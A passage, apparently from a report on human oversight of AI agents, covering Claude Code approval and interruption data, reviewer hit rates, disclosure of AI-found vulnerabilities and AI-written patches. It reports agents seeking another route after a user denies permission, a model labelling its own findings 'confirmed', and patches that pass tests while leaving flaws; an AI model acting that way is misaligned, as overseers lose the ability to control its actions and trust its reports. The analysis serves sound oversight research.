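Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer of the agent's actions individually, but they interrupt it more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and the figure rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

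Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop."

The data fit that reading but don't show that watching catches as many mistakes as approving each step. Someone who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Users also interrupt for many reasons. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. An interruption can't undo an email the agent has already sent, although Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions through its public interface were irreversible.

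Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans have used the automated check by default. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Making review informative, and what it costs

Approval is more informative when the reviewer has evidence that did not come from the agent, such as her own test of the Tarnpack crash file or a colleague's separate severity score. Anthropic applies the same principle to its automated check, which receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't bias it toward approval. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of earlier commands, the check performed worse. A persuasive summary may similarly affect human reviewers, although this test involved only software.

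Independent evidence takes resources to produce, and it can mislead if it is incomplete. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the automatic checks did not come from the agent, but every hidden defect still passed them.

A reviewer can also record her own judgement before she sees the agent's. This keeps the agent's answer from becoming the default and, like a shadow run, shows how often she would have agreed anyway. But she has to do the whole job herself. At 30 minutes each, independent judgements on 15 of the 300 daily proposals would take seven and a half hours, almost a full day's work for a second engineer. Most companies could do this only for a small sample and for their most serious decisions.

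A company can measure the hit rate by inserting known errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers proposals that are wrong in a way that matters, and blocking those proposals before they can take effect. If 6 of the engineer's 300 daily proposals are planted, she will see 100 planted proposals in 17 working days. If she stops 60 of those 100, her hit rate is 60%, give or take 10 percentage points.

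The planted errors take only about ten minutes of her day, but someone has to invent realistic ones, and the system must never fail to block them. If they are more obvious than the agent's real mistakes, the estimate will be too high. Planted errors may also keep her alert by making bad proposals more frequent. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants saw their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

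Time is the hardest condition to meet. Participants in the same experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. At 10.8 minutes each, 300 proposals would take one reviewer 54 hours, or almost seven eight-hour days. Participants probably spent part of the extra five minutes repairing the defect rather than finding it, so doubling the review time would not necessarily lead everyone to resolve it.

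None of this helps if the reviewer can't refuse without penalty. A company that ranks engineers by how quickly they clear the queue punishes refusals, even if it doesn't intend to. Removing the penalty means accepting more false alarms and some missed deadlines. People do refuse in other circumstances. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A rejected plan may only mean the user prefers a different approach, but a plan at least gives her something to judge.

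*Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents typically look for another route after a user denies permission. A reviewer may therefore refuse one command and later approve another with the same effect. In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

### Who takes the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the people closest to an automated system often take the blame for failures they had little control over. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which collapses to protect the people inside, because taking the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Blaming the pilots leaves out how automation had shaped the situation they suddenly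 had to handle.

The engineer who reviews 300 proposals a day is in a similar position. If the agent is wrong 1% of the time and she catches 60% of its errors, she misses 1.2 a day, or about 300 in a working year. Each of those approvals is recorded under her name. If one causes serious harm, an investigator who looks only at that record will see that she approved it, but not that somebody else decided how many proposals she had to review.

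Naming an approver still does some good, because otherwise everyone involved can say that the system decided. People who know they will have to answer for a decision may examine it more closely, and an investigator knows whom to ask about the evidence available when it was made.

It's fairly clear that naming the reviewer improves records, but the experiments above can't show whether it makes reviewers more careful, because Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers had little at stake. A company could test this by having a random half of its reviewers sign their approvals and comparing how many planted errors each half stops. It should also count false alarms, since a reviewer who fears blame can protect herself by rejecting anything unfamiliar.

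Elish's objection applies to a named reviewer who lacks the means to do the job. The engineer can fairly be held responsible for an error she had the time and evidence to find. Responsibility for other errors belongs with whoever set the queue, the deadline and the contents of the approval request. The record should therefore show how many proposals she handled that day, what she opened before approving, and how she performed on planted errors. If she stops 60% of bad proposals in those tests, a manager who keeps sending her 300 proposals a day has accepted that the other 40% of bad ones will go through.

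## Disclosure of vulnerabilities that AI finds

In the Tarnpack case, an agent passed one finding to an engineer, who reported it. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's AI models had found 37,966 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software, and outside experts had reviewed about a sixth of them. A company that reviews every finding before reporting it delays its reports of most of the real flaws, but reporting findings unreviewed leaves the checking to maintainers, many of whom are unpaid.

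### Six choices in one disclosure

An agent can help with each of the six choices involved in reporting a flaw.

| Choice | What an agent can do | What people settle now |
|---|---|---|
| Is the flaw real? | Write and run a proof of concept | Reviewers confirm some findings before they go out, and the maintainers give their own verdict |
| How severe is it? | Propose a rating from the code | The maintainers rate it in their advisory |
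| Who should know? | Find the project's contact address and draft a report | The company that found the flaw decides whom to tell besides the maintainers |
| When should they know? | Send a report as soon as it is ready | The company decides whether to review it first |
| How many reports at once? | Hold reports back to stay under a limit | The company and the maintainers agree on the limit |
| When do details become public? | Keep track of deadlines | The company sets the deadline and grants extensions |

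An agent can help most in judging whether a flaw is real, because running the code tests this. When Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the database engine SQLite, it produced an input that crashed the program. Google Project Zero, a team that looks for vulnerabilities, called the agent's summary "almost ready to report directly". The other choices depend partly on facts that aren't in the code, such as how people deploy the software and how much time its maintainers have.

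### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard with figures on the vulnerabilities found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model it first offered only to selected organisations, and by its other Claude models. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that a model produces, before anyone checks it. Anthropic passes some candidates to six outside security firms, which try to reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainers. It sends other findings to maintainers directly.

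| Stage, as of 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of reviewed findings |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Reported after a firm's review | 1,862 | 36.6% of reports |
| Reported directly by Anthropic | 3,225 | 63.4% of reports |
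| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of reports |

The firms had not reviewed the other 31,590 candidates. Of the 6,009 findings they had confirmed, 1,862 (31%) had reached maintainers as reviewed reports. The remaining 4,147 are not all waiting to be reported, because the confirmed total includes duplicates of known flaws and Anthropic may have sent some findings directly to maintainers. But Anthropic acknowledges that limited capacity has left many confirmed bugs unreported.

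The low share of patches doesn't mean that the reports were wrong. Many are recent, and fixes take time.

### Why 94.2% may not apply to the rest

Given the dashboard's totals, the share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from 15.8%, if none of the unreviewed ones are real, to 99.0%, if all of them are. Applying the 94.2% to the whole list means assuming that unreviewed candidates are real at the same rate as reviewed ones.

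The findings that get reviewed are probably not a random selection. Anthropic gives priority to findings of critical and high severity, and a clear crash is probably more likely to reach a reviewer than a vague suspicion. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Echo, a software security company, raised the same objection to the figures for May, when the firms had confirmed 90.8% of 1,900 findings.

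Anthropic could estimate the share of real flaws among the unreviewed candidates to within about 5 percentage points by having the firms review 400 of them, chosen at random. The firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day between 22 May and 2 November, so at that rate the sample would take roughly 15 days.

The 94.2% also depends on what counts as real. It includes duplicates, as well as flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. A firm can therefore confirm a finding that the maintainers don't consider a vulnerability.

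curl is a program and library for transferring data, with perhaps thirty billion installations. In its first scan of curl, Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes lead developer Daniel Stenberg, who was amused that an AI had confirmed its own findings. In *The pressure*, Stenberg says that only one of the five was a vulnerability, and that its severity was low.

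A larger test followed in November. Anthropic had launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that choose to join. Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes the company's description of the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". curl joined and received 45 vulnerability reports in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

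- 5 were vulnerabilities (11.1%)
- 36 were ordinary bugs (80%)
- 3 were not bugs
- 1 was completely wrong, and following its advice would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, close to the firms' 94.2%. The model was good at finding defects but poor at judging which were vulnerabilities.

The 11% can't be applied to all of Anthropic's candidates either. The model had rated 44 of these findings as low severity and one as medium, whereas the firms concentrate on more severe ones. curl had also recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. An earlier test of OSS Scanner covered 97 findings in 48 projects, all of high or critical severity. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anthropic said that 85 met its criteria for disclosure, 11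 were genuine but duplicates, and one was invalid. Unreviewed reports may therefore be much more useful for severe flaws than for minor ones.

### How severe is it?

The firms' reviews of severe findings are a better test of the model's ratings. By May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. Anthropic reported that 1,587 were real and that reviewers rated 1,094 (62.4% of those assessed) high or critical. Reviewers therefore rejected 165 findings and lowered the severity of another 493.

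The model has the code but often lacks information about the conditions in which people run it. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program for managing automated workflows, as critical. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Help Net Security compares the model's ratings with later assessments for 27 published flaws, including this one. The model overrated 13 and underrated one, and only one of the eight flaws it rated critical was still rated critical in the later assessment.

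The model had rated none of those 27 flaws low, so they can't indicate how often it underrates a serious one. If reviewers start with the findings the model rated most severe, an underrated flaw may wait for months. Underrating is probably more dangerous than overrating, because an overrated flaw wastes some of a reviewer's time but still gets reviewed.

Severity can also determine whether a report stays private. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, explains that curl decided to handle low- and medium-severity reports in public from 26 October and keep only high and critical ones private. Under this policy, he posted the 45 reports from OSS Scanner as public issues, and the team then assessed them. Public handling lets more people help, but if a flaw proves worse than first rated, its details are already public.

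### What "direct" means

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* states that every report the company sends "generally reflects" a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed. That is hard to reconcile with a dashboard showing that 63.4% of reports went out directly.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because the dashboard says direct reports lack "the same independent check", which means review by an outside firm. Anthropic's own researchers could have looked at them, and its staff did assess a few of the severe findings counted in May. For humans to have confirmed half of the 5,087 reports, Anthropic's staff would need to have confirmed at least 682 of the 3,225 direct ones. The dashboard doesn't show how many they checked.

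Good evidence suggests that many direct reports had no human review. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* counts 1,129 reports that Anthropic had sent without validation, at maintainers' request, by late May. By October, the company had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports on request, according to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

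The October figure is higher than the 3,225 direct reports on the November dashboard, possibly because Anthropic lowered its totals in November. It had found that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and it also stopped counting some that it had withdrawn. If this explains the difference, maintainers had received well over a thousand reports that Anthropic later removed from its count.

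When Anthropic sends a report that nobody has reviewed, its model has decisional status over whether the maintainers receive it, but only advisory status on whether the flaw is a vulnerability, because the maintainers decide that. This is reasonable if the maintainers asked for raw findings and can stop them, as OSS Scanner allows. But the policy should state the exception, because a maintainer who reads it now would expect a person to have confirmed most reports.

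### Publication deadlines from January 2027

Anthropic is also giving maintainers less time before it publishes details of a flaw. For reports it sends on or after 1 January 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days if the flaw is of critical or high severity and after 45 days otherwise, or once a patch is out, if that is sooner. Reports sent before then keep the old 90-day deadline.

The policy allows several departures from these deadlines:

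- Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days.
- If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is 7 days, with a possible extension of another 7.
- If the maintainers don't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator and publish when the deadline expires.
- Once a patch is available, Anthropic generally waits 30 days before it publishes full technical details, so that users can install the patch first.

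Suppose Anthropic reports a high-severity flaw on 4 January. Without a patch, details become public on 3 February, or on 17 February with an extension. If the maintainers release a patch on 20 January, Anthropic can announce the flaw then, but would normally withhold the full technical details until 19 February.

A severity rating can now shorten the deadline by 15 days, and the model's ratings tend to be too high. Anthropic generally defers to maintainers who disagree with a rating, but maintainers have to read the report in time to object.

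The number of reports that arrive together matters as much as the deadline. Severe flaws take about two weeks to fix on average, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, so thirty days may be enough for one. But a small team that receives four such reports on the same day and fixes them one after another would need about eight weeks, and the policy allows only 44 days even with an extension. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, and the policy commits the company to seeking agreement on a sustainable pace before it sends a project large numbers of findings.

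### What OpenAI and Google require

OpenAI's rule on review is stricter than Anthropic's because it doesn't include the qualifier "generally". OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to check every finding from an automated system for accuracy, reproducibility and quality before the company releases it. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews it. The policy doesn't specify how long the engineer should spend on the review or what she must reproduce herself.

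OpenAI sets no fixed deadline for publication and usually waits for the maintainers' consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, there is credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to act. It may also inform government agencies or national response teams. Maintainers therefore don't have to work against a fixed deadline, but users can't know how long a flaw will stay secret. OpenAI expects its procedures to change substantially as security research becomes more automated, so the rule on human review may not last.

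Google described a similar practice for Big Sleep in August 2025. Spokesperson Kimberly Samra said that a human expert was involved before vulnerabilities were reported, but that the agent had found and reproduced each one without human intervention (Dataconomy, 2025). Her statement is over a year old and may no longer describe Big Sleep. *Google Cloud unveils AI harness that finds flaws fast* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a different Google system, which Google's security subsidiary Mandiant uses to search source code, combined agents with human expert review in August 2026.

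Google Project Zero's rules give vendors 90 days to fix a flaw (Willis, 2025). If a vendor meets that deadline, users have another 30 days to install the fix before Google publishes the details. In a trial that includes Big Sleep, Google also names the affected product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without describing the flaw. Users learn early that a fix should be coming, but attackers also learn which product to examine.

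### Who should do the checking

The usual argument for human review is that it protects maintainers from false reports, and curl used to be a clear example. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports submitted to its reward programme were real vulnerabilities. Stenberg puts the share for 2025 at under 5%, after a surge of AI-written reports about flaws that didn't exist. curl ended the rewards in January 2026.

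That argument is now out of date. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that such reports have practically disappeared since the spring. According to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*, the confirmed share was back to 15–16% by April, and roughly another 30% of reports described ordinary bugs.

The problem now is the number of good reports. curl accepted no reports in July to give its team a rest, as Stenberg (2026) had announced in *curl summer of bliss*. The team received only seven in the first week of August, but about ten a day during a stretch of October. Stenberg (2026) writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that each report takes hours to days to assess. At three hours each, ten reports a day would occupy nearly four people full-time.

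A reviewer could still save curl a lot of work by removing duplicates, separating vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, and putting a short explanation at the top of each report, since Stenberg finds AI-written reports far too long. At three hours each, the 45 reports from OSS Scanner took 135 hours to assess, or 27 hours per vulnerability. If Anthropic had paid a firm to sort them, the curl team could have spent 15 hours on the five vulnerabilities, though it might never have heard about the 36 bugs. It seems fair for Anthropic to bear most of the cost of this sorting, because it controls how many reports its models generate.

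Some maintainers prefer unreviewed reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify them immediately.

The main argument against requiring review is that attackers may find the same flaws during the review. People using widely available AI tools already report the same flaw to maintainers several days in a row, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-balancing program HAProxy, concludes that embargoes on such flaws are pointless because somebody else can publish them the next day. Garrity points to flaws that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported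 them, so others may have found them independently.

A long queue of flaws is dangerous even when the risk for any single flaw is small. If attackers have a 0.5% chance each week of discovering a particular flaw, the chance that they find it within 26 weeks is 1 − 0.995²⁶, or about 12%. With 1,000 such flaws waiting, they would find about 120 in half a year. The weekly rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one.

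The queue is also growing. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's models added about 91 candidates a day, more than three times as many as the firms reviewed. At the firms' pace, reviewing the remaining 31,590 candidates would take over three years even if the models produced no more. In June, Garrity estimated 2.4 years.

However, skipping review would help less than these figures suggest. Over the same period, Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by about 21 a day and its count of patched flaws by about 3. The gap will narrow somewhat because patches lag behind reports, but many flaws that leave Anthropic's queue evidently move to a maintainer's queue, and users remain exposed while flaws wait in either one.

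Human review is therefore probably best used to get severe flaws to maintainers first, rather than to check every finding equally. Anthropic already prioritizes these flaws, but it relies partly on its model to identify them. Random checks of low-rated findings would show how many severe flaws the model misses.

People can also make some decisions before the agent starts. Before scanning its projects, the Apache Software Foundation had people review each project's threat model, which describes the attacks the project is meant to withstand. The foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale* reports that scans with a reviewed threat model cost about a fifth less and let maintainers exclude findings outside its scope. This review is a form of Baum and Laux's anticipatory oversight. It addresses the mistake the AI model made most often with curl, and people have to do it only once per project,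 apart from updates. However, every later scan could miss an attack that the threat model wrongly excludes.

### Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

Companies can choose their own policies on most AI-found flaws, but the EU now sets deadlines once attackers start using one. Until September 2026, companies disclosed vulnerabilities mainly through voluntary arrangements, as Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *Get Ready*, point out. The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send:

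- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available.

The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, receives them at the same time, except in particularly exceptional circumstances. Manufacturers must also report severe security incidents by the same first two deadlines and submit a final report within a month.

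Most of the flaws on Anthropic's dashboard would not trigger these duties. TechTarget notes that the rules leave out routine bugs and vulnerabilities that a manufacturer patches before anyone exploits them. An AI-written report that a flaw exists therefore doesn't start the 24-hour clock, but one with reliable evidence of an attack could. Jones Day (2026) says the duty covers products already on the market, and Addleshaw Goddard says it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting them. In the Tarnpack case, the duty would probably fall on companies that sell products containing the library.

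A person can check the basic evidence of an attack within 24 hours, but often can't complete a full investigation in that time. In its guidance, the European Commission expects manufacturers to update their notifications as they learn more, so she can approve a short warning on the first day without a full investigation and correct it later.

It is harder to decide when the 24 hours begin. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to define what counts as becoming aware and who makes that assessment. Suppose a monitoring agent detects signs of an attack at 8 pm on Friday, and an engineer first reads its alert at 9 am on Monday. If the manufacturer became aware when the agent raised the alert, the early warning was due on Saturday evening, and the engineer has 11 hours left to prepare the full notification. If it became aware only when she read the alert, she still has 24 hours to send the warning.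 A manufacturer could avoid this uncertainty by having someone on call at weekends, or by authorising the agent to send the early warning when nobody responds in time.

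## Patching with AI-written fixes

AI agents can write both reports and fixes, often in under an hour. But a fix protects nobody until a maintainer merges it into the main code, someone releases the new version and deployers install it.

| Step | What software can check | What those checks can miss | Can people undo it? | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | The code compiles | Whether it repairs the cause | Yes, by discarding the draft | Whoever runs the agent |
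| Verifying | The crash is gone and existing tests pass | Changes in behaviour that no test covers | Yes, if someone notices the wrong verdict | Whoever chooses the checks |
| Merging | The fix works with the rest of the code | Whether the maintainers want this behaviour | Usually, but public code reveals the flaw | The maintainers |
| Releasing | The new version runs on test machines | Unusual configurations | Partly: withdrawing it doesn't repair machines that have it | The maintainers or vendor |
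| Installing | The service restarts and responds | Rare uses and slow damage to data | Only with a way back, such as a separate backup | The deployer |

### How CodeMender writes and checks a fix

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is an agent for the first two steps. It uses a debugger and a code browser to look for the cause of a flaw before it changes anything (Popa and Flynn, 2025, *Introducing CodeMender*). In one case, the crash report pointed to a memory overflow, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested elements while reading an XML file.

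CodeMender has several analysis tools:

- **Static analysis** examines the code without running it.
- **Dynamic analysis** observes the program as it runs.
- **Fuzzing** feeds the program large numbers of altered inputs to see whether any cause a failure.
- **Differential testing** runs two versions on the same inputs and compares the results.
- **SMT solvers** work out whether any values could satisfy a set of logical conditions, for example whether a position in a list could ever exceed the list's length.

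A separate language model then compares the original and modified code to check whether the program still does the same job. If the model finds a problem, CodeMender revises the patch.

In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, the largest of which had 4.5 million lines of code. Human researchers at Google reviewed every patch before submitting it, and the maintainers then decided whether to accept it. Google doesn't report how many drafts its researchers rejected, so we can't tell from the 72 fixes how often CodeMender is right without their review.

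CodeMender also rewrites code that has no known flaw. In libwebp, a widely used image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. Popa and Flynn say the annotations would have made it impossible to exploit a 2023 flaw that attackers had used against iPhones.

Google opened CodeMender to customers as a preview in July 2026. *Now in preview* (Gerstenhaber and Viernickel, 2026) explains that CodeMender now builds an exploit for each suspected flaw and runs it in an isolated environment that the customer manages. It then writes and tests a fix, which a developer must review and approve before it enters the code. CodeMender's role in merging is therefore still advisory. It may have more control over which flaws people look at, because a flaw that it fails to exploit could drop down the list even if a better attacker would succeed.

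### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The usual automatic check of a patch replays the input that caused the crash and runs the project's existing tests. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that a patch can pass this check even though attackers can still reach the flaw by another path.

*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language. When a program calls a function with 15 or more arguments, mruby's compiler should pack them into one array. For a certain kind of assignment, the compiler used the wrong limit and left 15 arguments separate. The part of mruby that runs the program then treated the first argument as the array and read memory it shouldn't have.

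The mruby developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead added a check, at the point of the crash, that the first argument was an array. This stopped the reported crash, but similar assignments elsewhere still caused crashes. If the first argument happened to be an array, mruby treated it as the complete list of arguments and silently returned a wrong result.

This example also shows a weakness in judging a patch by whether it preserves behaviour. The original program already gave wrong answers, so the correct fix changes its behaviour on harmless inputs, and a judge that compares old and new code might prefer an incorrect patch. Shen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each patch with a version of the program that they had repaired and checked by hand, but a maintainer facing a new flaw has no such version.

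They tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. These were the best three:

| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Also stopped related crashes | Also preserved correct behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 81.2% | 58.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |

If a company tested patches only against the original crash, it would accept about 97 of every 100, and about 40 of those 97 would be wrong. Agents would probably make fewer errors on ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws that cause a crash elsewhere in the code. They also altered the code so that agents couldn't repeat a published fix from memory. On an older benchmark without this precaution, about a quarter of the agents' patches were nearly identical to the developers' own. Spending up to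 five times as much per flaw barely improved the results.

Sometimes more testing can't settle whether a patch is right, because the answer depends on what the maintainers want. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) discusses a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which produces a sequence of numbers. One patch stops the crash and still accepts a number together with a number written as text, as PHP is meant to. Another stops the crash by rejecting that combination. Both pass the old tests, and only a test that the developers wrote for their own fix distinguishes them.

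The Tarnpack maintainers face the same kind of choice between their strict patch and their tolerant one. They could write a test that only one of the patches would pass, but they would first have to decide which behaviour they want.

Le and colleagues built a set of 112 real bugs that come with developers' tests. Newer models did only slightly better on these tests, although they had become better at stopping crashes. A reasonable patch can also fail the developers' tests because it follows a different design, so a failure doesn't always mean the patch is unsafe.

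Researchers disagree about whether a wrong patch is still useful. Le and colleagues consider a patch that stops the crash but breaks part of a feature worse than no patch, because it gives false assurance. *SoK* (2025), a survey of automated repair, argues that a patch that only blocks the dangerous code can protect users while developers turn it into a proper fix. Both can be right, depending on what the maintainers do next. Labeling the patch as temporary and keeping the report open gives them time to write a proper fix, but if they close the report, nobody is likely to look for the remaining flaw.

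### Patching without human help

In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US military's research agency DARPA, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours without human help to find and patch flaws in C and Java projects. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that each team received $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. A proof that a flaw existed earned up to 2 points and a correct patch up to 6, with more points for earlier submissions.

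The organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. The patched flaws were 68% of those planted and 80% of those found.

| Team | Final score | Points from patches | Share of its patches that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
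| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 171.0 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 100.9 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 210.7 | 101.6 | 31.7% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 68.8 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 54.3 | 100% |

The other two teams scored 105.0 and 9.6. Theori came third and won $1.5 million even though about two-thirds of its patches were wrong. DARPA kept the penalties for inaccuracy low to encourage experiments. A system with 50% accuracy on a challenge lost 6% of its points there, and one with 40% lost 13%. But a hospital that installed wrong patches could lose far more than it gained from the correct ones.

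Shellphish's strict filter, which included five minutes of fuzzing after each patch, probably contributed to its perfect record. Zhang and colleagues caution that the particular flaws Shellphish patched may also have helped.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful proof, patch, assessment of a report or bundle of related findings as a task, so this figure is not the price of a patch. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, but that total also covered searching the code and everything else the systems did.

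The systems often failed for mundane reasons. The Trail of Bits and Theori systems stopped working partway through the final, and a bug kept another team's system from submitting most of its patches. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three. Even if nobody approves an agent's patches, someone therefore needs to notice when it stops working.

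They also gave the 63 flaws to two simpler agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and had two people check the results independently. Claude Code produced patches that passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but the reviewers found the patches for 20 of those wrong. The other agent's patches passed for 57 flaws, and the reviewers found 26 of those wrong. Some patches put an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop instead of removing its cause. Others introduced new bugs or changed results, and one image patch produced the wrong colours at the edges. The manual check took two person-weeks.

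The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 and says the teams supplied 11 patches, all for Java projects, while Zhang and colleagues count 25 flaws and 12 patches. People handled disclosing the flaws, and the final didn't include merging or installing anything. The final therefore shows that systems can write and submit useful patches unattended, but not that they can deploy them safely.

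### What a maintainer decides

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) examined whether project maintainers would merge AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark is a set of programming problems from real open-source projects, with automated tests that determine whether an AI agent has solved each one. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes. They would have refused to merge about half of the ones that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency between the maintainers' decisions.

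These were mostly ordinary bugs, and the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. The result therefore better indicates what happens if nobody reviews a change than what an agent and a maintainer could achieve together.

Software can make this review easier. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) presents a tool that generates tests on which two patches behave differently. For Tarnpack, such a tool could produce a harmless file that the strict patch rejects and the tolerant one opens. A maintainer could decide in a minute whether Tarnpack should open that file, without imagining the case while reading the code.

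### Choosing which patch to install first

Once a fix is out, each deployer has to decide how urgently to install it, and a severity score alone isn't enough to decide this. CERT/CC therefore developed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which replaces the single score with a decision tree, a short series of questions whose answers lead to an action.

The version used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, asks about four things:

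- **Exploitation:** whether attackers are using the flaw, only a public proof of concept exists, or neither.
- **Automation:** whether an attacker could script the whole attack and repeat it against many targets.
- **Technical impact:** whether the attacker gains partial or total control of the affected software.
- **Mission and well-being:** how much the organisation's essential work depends on the system, and how badly a failure could harm people.

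Of the four possible results, Track means installing the fix on the normal schedule, and Track* means also watching closely for changes. Attend means telling supervisors and installing the fix sooner than normal. Act means involving senior leaders and installing the fix as soon as possible.

Suppose the Tarnpack fix is out and somebody has published a proof of concept, but nobody has reported an attack. A hospital uses Tarnpack in the website where patients upload documents, and a small office uses it only to open its own backups.

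| Question | Hospital website | Small office |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
| Can attackers automate it? | Yes | No |
| Technical impact | Total | Total |
| Mission and well-being | High | Low |
| **Result** | **Attend** | **Track** |

If attacks begin the next day, the hospital's result rises to Act, while the office's stays at Track.

An agent can answer the question about exploitation by watching public lists of attacked flaws, and it can propose an answer on technical impact from the code. The hospital has to judge how much it depends on its website. If the agent wrongly recorded that dependence as "medium" instead of "high" before the attacks began, the result would fall from Attend to Track* and the fix would wait for the normal schedule. A manager can correct that answer without understanding the code, which is harder to do with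 a score of 8.8.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of a bad patch

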